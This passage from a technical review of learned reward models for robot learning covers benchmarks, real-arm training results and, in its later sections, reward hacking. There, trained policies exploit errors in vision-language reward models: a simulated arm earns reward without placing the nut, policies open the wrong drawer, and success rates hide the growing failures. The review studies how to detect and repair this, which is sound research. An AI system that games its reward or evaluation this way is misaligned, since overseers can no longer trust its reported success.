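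The direction test has a similar problem. Nine in ten of its steps are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" gets most of them right. Liang and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. This program scores 0.47, and half of the 18 specialised models tested with a single view score lower.

### A camera that misses the outcome

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K don't fully show whether the task succeeded. Annotators labelled 715 views as sufficient, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient. For 347 of the partial or insufficient views, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same execution, so the two videos differ only in camera view.

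Macro-F1 was lower on the weaker view for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.13. In one successful execution, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows all of this, and Claude Opus 5.5 gives the attempt a final score of 1.00. The wrist camera shows only the front of the drawer, and the final score is 0.04. The second score is badly wrong, though a low score is reasonable when the video shows only a closed drawer. The model has no way to mark the outcome as unclear.

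On 22 views with no evidence of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted a rise in progress for 55% to 99% of the frame pairs. These answers were often right because the task was usually advancing out of sight, but nothing in the images supported them. The models answered this way partly because the prompt required them to choose one of two directions even when the evidence was ambiguous. When the same models scored the whole video instead, they kept their scores almost constant, which is more reasonable, although the direction test counts it as an error.

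Adding cameras helps models built to use them. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which has separate inputs for three cameras, gained 0.07 to 0.10 in macro-F1 on executions recorded by three cameras, and SOLE-R1 gained 0.05. All five models did better with a weak main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain arises because the single-view test put it at a disadvantage by filling all three of its inputs with the same image.

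On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls also rose, from 0.35 to 0.51, when each comparison of two moments included all three views. That is still far from reliable, but no change of prompt improved it as much.

The models' predictions also depend on which camera comes first. Liang and colleagues reran 18 clips with the main camera swapped, and the models' predicted directions matched the original run 10 to 49 percentage points less often than when the input was rerun unchanged. A robot's reward could therefore change if someone connects the cameras in a different order.

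Sometimes the evidence occupies only a small part of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues located the region that determines the outcome, such as the place where a peg meets its hole, and cropped the video to it. This raised the accuracy of their best model by 2.4 percentage points without any training. More reasoning did not help, and the models tended to write longer explanations when they were wrong.

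Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that can decline to answer. It receives a demonstration, as images or written steps, and a single picture of the current scene. It then finds the closest step in the demonstration and estimates progress from there, or returns "N/A" if the picture and the demonstration don't match. To create cases where "N/A" is correct, the researchers altered either the demonstration or the picture, but not both. For example, the demonstration might show a red cup while the edited picture shows a bowl.

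This detects a mismatch, not a hidden outcome. If the robot's arm blocks the view of the red cup, the scene still fits the demonstration and only the decisive detail is missing. The model also refuses too often when the camera moves, apparently even when the picture contains what it needs. It wrongly answered "N/A" for 0.1% of pictures taken from the demonstration's viewpoint and 11.7% of those taken from another. For Intern3.5-VL-38B, a general-purpose model, the rate rose from 0.5% to 51%.

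### General-purpose or specialised models?

The strongest general-purpose models do best on most of this evidence. On RRM-Bench-1K, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 detect falls better than any specialised model given one view, and they also rank finished attempts better. Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked only about success or failure. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balanced accuracy, 0.77, and the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.75, compared with 0.62 for RoboReward-8B.

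General-purpose models are not always better, however. The specialised Flora-Rewarder ranks finished attempts about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and much better than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, whose F1 for falls on whole videos is only 0.12. Specialised models also do better on wrong destinations and reworded instructions, and Robometer is the best filter.

The models compared differ in several ways at once. Robometer and RoboReward-4B are small, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer systems from companies that build the strongest models available. Size alone does not explain the gap, because the larger and smaller versions of one specialised model differed by less than 0.03 in macro-F1. VLAC-Cut is large and was trained on executions with failures, reversals and recoveries. That data may explain its lead in detecting falls, but it still gave full credit to half the failures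 that merely looked like success.

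## Do robots trained on these rewards learn the task?

In most published trials the robots improved, and in several the success rate rose from 20% or less to 70% or more. But nearly all of these robots started with a policy that could already do the task sometimes, and people reset the scene between attempts, so only part of the gain comes from the reward model.

### How the reward enters training

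Lee and colleagues use the simplest arrangement, with RoboReward's grade at the end of the attempt as the only reward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use Robometer at every step instead. They combine its progress score $p_t$, between 0 and 1, with a fixed penalty for each step that passes without success:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} p_t & \text{if the task is complete,}\\ p_t - 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

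As with DenseReward's score minus 1, a robot gains nothing by stalling.

This set-up also uses Robometer to judge when the task is complete. If its estimated probability of success passes 0.6, the attempt ends as a success. If that hasn't happened after 240 steps, the attempt ends as a failure. A false report of success gives the robot the highest reward and also ends the attempt before the robot can try the rest of the task. Repeated checking makes false reports more likely. If a model checked all 240 steps, and each check had an independent 1-in-200 chance of wrongly reporting success, about 70% of failed attempts would count as successes.

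Robometer doesn't have to score each step while the robot is moving. Many training algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so Liang and colleagues store each step immediately and add its reward once Robometer has computed it.

Both teams train their robots with an algorithm called DSRL. It needs a policy that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. DSRL leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second network to choose the noise, so that the resulting movements earn more reward. This limits the search to movements the original policy can already generate.

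### Do more accurate scores train better policies?

Learned progress scores beat learned yes-or-no scores in Lee and colleagues' simulated comparison, which used three tasks from the Robomimic collection and three training runs for each reward. Policies learned well from the true success signal, which was also yes-or-no, so the problem was predicting success, not using a yes-or-no reward. A progress grade that is off by one still carries most of the information, whereas a wrong yes-or-no prediction reverses the reward.

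To test whether accuracy matters, they then saved the five-grade progress model at several stages of training, measured each version's average error on simulated attempts it had not trained on, and ran reinforcement learning with each version until the policies stopped improving. More accurate versions produced more successful policies (r = 0.83), and differences in accuracy account for about 69% of the variation in policy success (r²).

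The result supports using benchmarks to choose a reward model, but the evidence is very limited. All the versions came from one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, before, during and after its reward training, and all the policies learned the same three tasks with the same algorithm. A half-trained model is probably worse than the finished one in nearly every respect, so we would expect it to have higher error and its rewards to produce weaker policies. Choosing between two finished models is usually harder, because one may miss successes while the other rewards failures, and both can have the same average error.

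### RoboReward on a real arm

Lee and colleagues ran their real-robot experiment with a WidowX arm and a policy trained on demonstrations of household tasks. They tested two tasks in settings new to the policy: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, in attempts of at most 70 steps. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving the toy | Opening the drawer |
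|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward produced about two-thirds of the gain from human rewards on the first task and seven-eighths on the second. The human rewards worked better even though they were coarser, since the person gave only a 1 for success and a 0 otherwise, while RoboReward uses five grades.

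With 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be chance on either task (10 successes against 15 for the toy, 16 against 18 for the drawer). RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the toy, 10 successes against 2, is much less likely to be chance. But repeated trials only measure how good one trained policy is, not whether a second training run with the same reward would have given a similar result.

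Gemini gave its top grade when the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. This is consistent with Gemini's poor result with the toy, because a policy that already earns full reward at that point gains little by letting go.

### When the reward model also ends the attempt

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a Franka arm at a cluttered table, starting from $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot policy. In the first task, the arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table, and the rack blocked the gripper if it came in too low. In the second, it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. A vision-language model split this task into two stages, and the reward model determined when the robot could move on to the second stage. Training took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

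| Task | Starting policy | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn into pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The paper reports a 2.5-times advantage for Robometer, which is the average of two ratios, about 1.5 for the bowl and 3.5 for the corn. Averaging the success rates first gives 78% against 38%, a ratio of about 2.

Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's weaker result to false detections of success. During training on the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success detections were wrong, often because the robot was handling some other object. All 18 of Robometer's were correct. In the corn task, $\pi_0$ tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this as a 5, which advanced the robot to the lid step. By the end of training, the policy was dropping the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

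The counts make this explanation convincing, but RoboReward was built to grade finished attempts. Here it scored attempts that were still under way, and any score of 5 ended the attempt. Liang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter version, whereas Lee and colleagues used the larger one. The result shows that RoboReward 4B is a poor stop signal in a cluttered scene, but it is weaker evidence about how well RoboReward grades finished attempts. Surprisingly, the bowl policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, even though nearly nine in ten of the reported successes were false.

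A general-purpose model can have the same problem. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) introduces Demo2Reward, which uses demonstrations to improve the prompt for a vision-language model that judges success. In one experiment, a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, with three training runs for each reward. The original prompt produced frequent false positives, which led to a substantially weaker policy. The improved prompt led to a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts, matching policies trained with a hand-defined success check. The comparison covers only one task, but the robot and training algorithm stayed the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

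### Learning from stored recordings

A reward model can also help a robot that learns only from existing recordings. Liang and colleagues collected 30 successful and 45 failed attempts at putting bread in an oven with a small SO-101 arm. The second task was putting a red bowl on a blue plate. They collected 20 successes and 15 failures for this task and for each of two others in the same cluttered scene. They added rewards to these recordings and trained policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm. Policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a sparse reward at the end.

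Liang and colleagues tried three discount factors with each reward, and Robometer did best with the lowest, 0.9. At that setting, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its value, compared with about 60% at 0.99. A sparse reward therefore has little effect on the early steps, while Robometer's scores give the algorithm nearby rewards to learn from. Lower discount factors also make value estimates less noisy. RoboReward helped no more than the sparse reward. They attribute this to its coarse grades and its tendency to score poor attempts highly.

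In another experiment, the reward model only selected the training data. Liang and colleagues recorded 50 sessions in which a two-armed robot did five jobs in random order, such as stirring a pot or opening a red drawer. They cut the sessions into 615 unlabelled pieces. For each instruction, they kept the 100 pieces that Robometer ranked highest and trained a large pretrained policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, to imitate them. On the pot and the drawer, success was on average 4.5 times as high as with the best other selection method.

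The ratio is large partly because the alternatives did badly. The other methods also found many relevant pieces, but more of theirs showed failures or clumsy attempts. Policies trained on pieces chosen by SigLIP, an image-text matching model, often reached for the right object but then failed to complete the task. The weakness of similarity scores seen earlier carried over to these policies through their training data.

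### Value functions inside robot foundation models

Some developers build the scoring into the robot's own policy model. These policies, often called robot foundation models, start from a vision-language model and learn to output movements. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes one trained on demonstrations to predict the next action and the number of steps left until the goal. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues then froze one copy to calculate rewards while another copy practised. If $d(o_t)$ is the predicted number of steps left, the reward is the fall in $d$ from one step to the next, as in VIP, and an attempt counts as a success once $d$ falls below a small threshold. They found this threshold much more reliable than a separately trained yes-or-no output.

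The reward also has a useful side effect. Let $V = -d$, so that $V$ is the value of a state if the demonstrator carried on from there at a cost of 1 per step. The reward then splits into two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is ordinary potential-based shaping. The first term is a penalty that grows with the number of steps a demonstrator would still need. It favours states from which the demonstrators finished quickly, so the robot can become faster than they were without straying far from what they knew how to do.

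On real robots that push blocks around a table, about 20 hours of practice raised success from about 63% to about 88%, while adding only 3% to the number of recorded attempts. Success before practice was nearly the same whether the model had learned from 20% or 80% of the demonstrations, so practice helped where more demonstrations had barely changed the result. The robots also learned to push a plastic banana, which was not in the robot demonstrations. Inaccurate pushes made it spin, but the robots learned to push from the middle or the tips, and success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours.

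The scores were not enough on their own in one simulated task, in which two arms had to push a peg fully into a socket. None of the cameras showed whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a small bonus from the simulator when it was. They also found that success could fall if training continued past its best point. They finished this work in April 2024, before most of the reward models described here existed.

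The company Physical Intelligence uses a value function in a different way. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, call their recipe RECAP, and it repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far. Each step costs 1, success costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. For an attempt that succeeds, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left.
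3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action as positive or negative.

The label depends on the action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps to get the red cup into the sink. Ten steps later it predicts 40. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60, or +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the cup in those ten steps and the prediction rises to 90, the advantage is −40. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the positive label, and so do all human corrections. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive label as part of its input and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

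Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success exceeded 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. In a narrower test, the policy at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

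RECAP's tasks are among the most demanding on which anyone has tested a learned score. But people still judge whether each attempt succeeded, so RECAP doesn't show that a model can replace them in this role. The value function uses their judgement to label each of the thousands of actions in an attempt, so one clumsy grasp in a successful attempt can still get a negative label.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

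The best way to test whether a reward model helps robots learn is to change only the reward model. Ghasemipour and colleagues did this in a simulated version of their block-pushing task. All policies started from the same kind of pretrained model, but their rewards came from one of three networks: a vision-language model, a network whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately, or a network with no pretraining. Policies did best with the vision-language model and worst with the network that had no pretraining. The vision-language model gave better policies with 20% of the demonstrations than the separately pretrained network did with 80%. Pretraining on images and text together therefore improved the reward itself, apart from any direct benefit to the policy.

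Liang and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation on policies that started with no skill. The policies learned to close a drawer and a microwave, with five training runs per reward. With a version of Robometer trained on other tasks from the same simulator, they needed only a quarter to a half as much practice as with a success signal alone. Versions trained without failed attempts or preferences helped less. The researchers had picked two tasks that policies could eventually learn from the success signal alone, so the experiment measures how much the reward speeds up learning, not whether it enables policies to learn a task they couldn't learn otherwise.

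The starting policy matters a great deal in the real-robot trials. A policy that moves the toy correctly 5% of the time will succeed about four times in the 86 or more attempts that Lee and colleagues' training allowed, even if it never improves, but one that starts at zero may never do anything the reward model can reward. SOLE-R1's robots learned many tasks starting from random movements, so a strong starting policy isn't always necessary, but MineCLIP's agents and most of the robots described here depended on earlier training.

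Another experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests how much a pretrained model can contribute. They used Robometer to rank proposals from DreamZero, a model that generates short videos of possible futures together with the actions that would lead to them. Success on a cluttered table rose from 20% to 70%. The good movements were already among DreamZero's proposals. DSRL probably improves success in a similar way, by making $\pi_0$ more likely to choose movements it could already make but seldom did.

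A good value function is evidently not enough, because the policy also needs a training algorithm that helps it learn well from that function. Amin and colleagues tried two established algorithms, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, on the data collected for their final T-shirt policy. Neither came close to RECAP in shirts folded per hour, and both struggled to improve on the policy the robot had before it practiced. The researchers did not train on the same data without a value function, so how much it adds is unknown.

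Training still required human work. Liang and colleagues call their online training automatic because Robometer ends the attempts, but a person still had to put the bowl back in the rack each time. In ReWiND's trials a person also judged success, and RECAP needs people for labels, resets and some corrections. Ghasemipour and colleagues came closest to doing without people. One person looked after three or four robots, stepping in when a block fell off the table or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. Block pushing needs less human help because the robot can start the next instruction wherever the blocks end up, whereas a pot with its lid already on needs someone to take the lid off before the robot can practice putting it on again.

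## What happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward?

In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. This requires no intent, because training makes any behavior that earns reward more frequent, including movements rewarded by mistake.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, published in June 2026, reports a clear case of a policy exploiting reward errors. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B classified the attempt so far as complete (1) or incomplete (0), and this was the policy's only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never put the nut on the peg.

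On clips cut from three successful demonstrations, the model wrongly labelled 5.3% of the unfinished ones as finished. Errors this infrequent can still be exploited, because a policy doesn't visit states at random. Once it finds a position that the model misjudges, it can stay there and collect a reward at every step. The model also recognised only 0.6% of the finished clips, so a policy had more to gain from the misjudged positions than from finishing the task. The problem is more severe than usual here because the researchers queried the model at every step, whereas in their other experiments they queried it only once per attempt.

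### Rewriting the instruction

The Demo2Reward method leaves the vision-language model unchanged and searches for a better instruction before the robot starts to practise. It needs three to ten demonstrations. From each demonstration, it cuts one clip ending at each step, so a 100-step demonstration gives 100 clips. A label records whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.

A second vision-language model then receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first model misjudged. It writes a new instruction $p$, which replaces the old one if it raises

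$$\hat O(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p).$$

TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. In a simulated task where the arm puts a can in its container, the model given the original instruction accepted all the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, often from the moment the gripper picked up the can. Its score was 0.739 + 0.010, or 0.749. With the best new instruction, the model accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007.

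An instruction that makes the model answer 0 to everything scores 1.000, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely moves on from it. The researchers therefore ran ten 100-step searches per task and kept the best result.

The formula gives one percentage point of false positives the same weight as the whole range of true positives, from 0% to 100%. Lee and colleagues explain such a preference by noting that rewarding a failure can reinforce the wrong behaviour, whereas failing to reward a success only weakens the signal. With the tuned instructions, the model does miss many successes. On three other simulated tasks, it accepted between 7% and 41% of the clips in which the task was finished.

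Policies still learned more from the tuned instructions than from the original ones. Success on four Meta-World tasks rose by up to 40%, and for pushing a mug under a coffee machine it came close to the level reached with the true reward. Policies trained with RoboReward or RoboCLIP had no meaningful success in the same tests, though the researchers suspect that RoboReward transferred badly to the simulator because it was trained on real recordings. On two of the tasks, they also tried using a larger vision-language model and having the model describe its reasoning, but neither helped.

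Some of the new instructions have little to do with the task. The one for the coffee machine requires a green dot to be visible near the spout, and an alternative instruction for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Such cues fit the three demonstrations but may not fit anything else, and the researchers warn that the method could overfit if the scene looks different during training. The zero false positives were also measured on the demonstrations used for tuning. These all end in success, so the search was never tested on an arm that competently did the wrong thing.

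### Too much reward or too little

A policy can have a low success rate without exploiting its reward. Schroeder and colleagues, who trained the reasoning reward model SOLE-R1, compared the highest progress that a reward model predicted with the highest true reward that the policy reached. High predicted progress with little true reward is reward hacking. If both are low, the reward model has correctly scored the failure as low progress but given the policy too little to learn from.

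When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were due to reward hacking. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from flat or noisy scores. Much of this difference came from the training data. When SOLE-R1 was trained only on expert videos, some of them partly reversed, it gave inflated scores to states that only looked close to the goal, and reward hacking increased substantially. Reward hacking also increased when Schroeder and colleagues left out the general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning.

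In all these cases, measuring true success would reveal the problem. But a policy can also exploit a reward while getting better at its task.

### Success and failure can rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated arm with the instruction "open the middle drawer". The drawer above it was already partly open. They sorted the executions into three outcomes using the simulator's record of where each drawer ended up, which the reward models never saw:

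- **Success:** the middle drawer is open by at least 54 mm.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails and the arm pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm.
- **Other failure:** everything else, mostly attempts that achieve little.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further for 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of each attempt. For comparison, they trained the same initial policy in the same way on the true reward, how far the middle drawer had opened. Later they ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. The table shows each outcome as a percentage of attempts.

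| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| True reward | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |

Training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 percentage points. Training with the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. All five Robometer runs showed the same pattern, as did three more on a second machine. Training with RoboReward-8B raised wrong-object failures by about twice as much as it raised success.

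On the real arm, wrong-object failures nearly tripled after training with Robometer. Policies trained on Robometer made this mistake 14 percentage points more often than those trained on the true reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The comparison used three training runs per reward and 40 trials per run, which makes it better evidence than most real-robot comparisons of reward models.

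The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so someone tracking only that number would have concluded that training was working. The dish-rack experiment also gave little warning, since Liang and colleagues had found no false successes from Robometer there. But the other objects on that table were different kinds of things, whereas the two drawers look alike and differ mainly in position.

Luo and colleagues also tried Robometer's own online training method, which uses its progress rewards and ends an attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. Success rose by 5.7 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.1. In a related set of drawer executions, this stopping rule would have been triggered in 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures.

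### Why the accuracy check passes

A common way to check a reward model is to compute AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the model's scores separate successes from failures. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

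Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on 512 executions by the initial policy. Its scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, where guessing would give 0.5. The overall AUROC was still 0.850, because it was 0.914 against the other failures.

The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, so

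$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, making the first term zero, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Attempts that achieve little are easy to recognise, and there are enough of them that the overall AUROC can hide almost any error on the rest.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer used the word "middle" at all by rescoring stored executions with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for successes fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the model clearly responds to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. This fits the tests in which reward models were barely sensitive to an object going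 to the wrong destination.

### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly below successes, at 0.61 on average against 0.64. It may seem that training should then favour success. To see why both grow, suppose that training looks for a policy with a high score that doesn't move too far from the initial policy. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the initial policy produces execution $i$, $p_i$ the probability after training, and $r_i$ the execution's score. Training maximises

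$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one execution to another gains nothing, so $r_i - \beta\log(p_i/q_i)$ must be the same for every execution. Solving for $p_i$ gives

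$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Each execution's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Adding up the executions that share an outcome $c$ then gives approximately

$$p(c) \approx q(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

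where $\bar r_c$ is the average score for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all executions. An outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the overall average. It doesn't have to score above success.

In the drawer task, the overall average was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The calculation below sets $\beta$ to 1.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share after |
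|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58% |

The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by about a third, while the share of other failures shrinks. With $\beta$ at 0.25, which allows the policy to move further, the shares become 42%, 31% and 27%. This calculation assumes that all executions with the same outcome have the same score. Actual scores vary, and the highest-scoring executions of each kind gain the most.

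Luo and colleagues avoided this simplification by reweighting the 512 actual executions, choosing $\beta$ so that the score rose as much as it did in training. The reweighting predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The method correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, perhaps because training can also create movements that the initial policy never made.

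Another set of runs, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, shows where the extra failures came from. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same random seeds before and after training, over five runs. Among attempts that had first failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training with Robometer mostly taught the policy to open a drawer, and the policy opened whichever one it happened to reach.

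Success can also fall when wrong-object failures get the very highest scores and training strongly favours them. The drop at least makes the problem easier to notice. In a simpler experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each leading to a particular way of moving. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4.

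### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's executions and their scores, so it can make predictions before any training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second simulated task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour, so stacking the decoy more often would mean stacking the target less often, without necessarily changing the number of attempts that stacked nothing. The score for stacking the decoy therefore has to be compared with the score for stacking the target instead of the average over all attempts.

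Robometer tended to score stacks higher when they were made with the cube in the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers wrote down a prediction for three arrangements, then trained three policies on each.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | More wrong-object stacks | 20% | 69% |
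| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, training on both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training against Robometer also raised success to 88% and 84% in the last two arrangements. The first two arrangements differ only in which cube is in which position, so the same reward model, robot and instruction can produce a good policy or a very bad one depending on how the cubes are arranged.

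The rule's prediction depends on which behaviours are compared. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Anyone comparing them with the overall average would have predicted an increase that didn't happen. Someone applying the rule to a new task has to work out which behaviours replace one another, as Luo and colleagues did by swapping the cubes.

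### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a check that anyone can run on a reward model before using it:

1. Run the initial policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

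A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the videos by watching them. This takes far less work than labelling the 5,040 attempts of a training run. The check was correct in all nine main studies by Luo and colleagues, who made the prediction before training in seven of them. On videos of the real arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the initial policy's wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

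Across the drawer runs with 24 fixed sequences, the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average predicted well how much wrong-object failures would grow, with a correlation of 0.80. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures barely predicted this growth, with a correlation of 0.10.

The check can only test mistakes that the initial policy already makes and that someone has labeled. If the policy never touches the upper drawer before training, there are no scores to average for that mistake. If nobody defines spilling as a separate failure, spills are grouped with other failures.

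### Changing what the reward model sees

When the check fails, keeping the policy closer to its starting point doesn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from that point, so stopping early reduces these failures but also reduces success. Luo and colleagues tried several changes to the reward instead.

One attempted fix was to subtract the score Robometer gives an execution for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". Because Robometer hardly distinguishes the two instructions, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Another attempted fix was to give no reward if any drawer other than the middle one moved by more than 1 mm. But another drawer had moved that far in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

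A small classifier trained to recognise success in this task raised the success rate by about 16 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But it needed 384 executions labelled by the simulator, and it applies only to this task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that needs no such labels. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will see. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the one named, the new frames show the upper drawer as it was at the start, with the arm pulling at nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while scores for successes fell only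 slightly.

Training on these scores raised drawer-opening success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as those trained on ordinary Robometer scores, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials rather than 24.2%. Redrawing the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement comes from the reset.

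This repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw any moment of an attempt, so it can help a real robot only if the policy trains in simulation first, as it did here. The program must also be given the objects the instruction refers to. Because it puts everything else back, it hides side effects as well as mistakes. A policy that opened the right drawer but knocked a vase off the cabinet would lose no reward, because every frame would show the vase in place.

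### How far the result reaches

The study covers two simulated tasks, one of which was also tested on a real arm, and each task had a small policy trained only for that task. The upper drawer was already partly open, which may have made the policy unusually likely to pull it. The experiments with fixed noise sequences also used the older reward model LIV. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of their 20 training runs, but in none of the six drawer runs with LIV. Exploitation therefore depends on the combination of policy, scene and reward model. The drawer result does not show how often reward models cause this problem in general.

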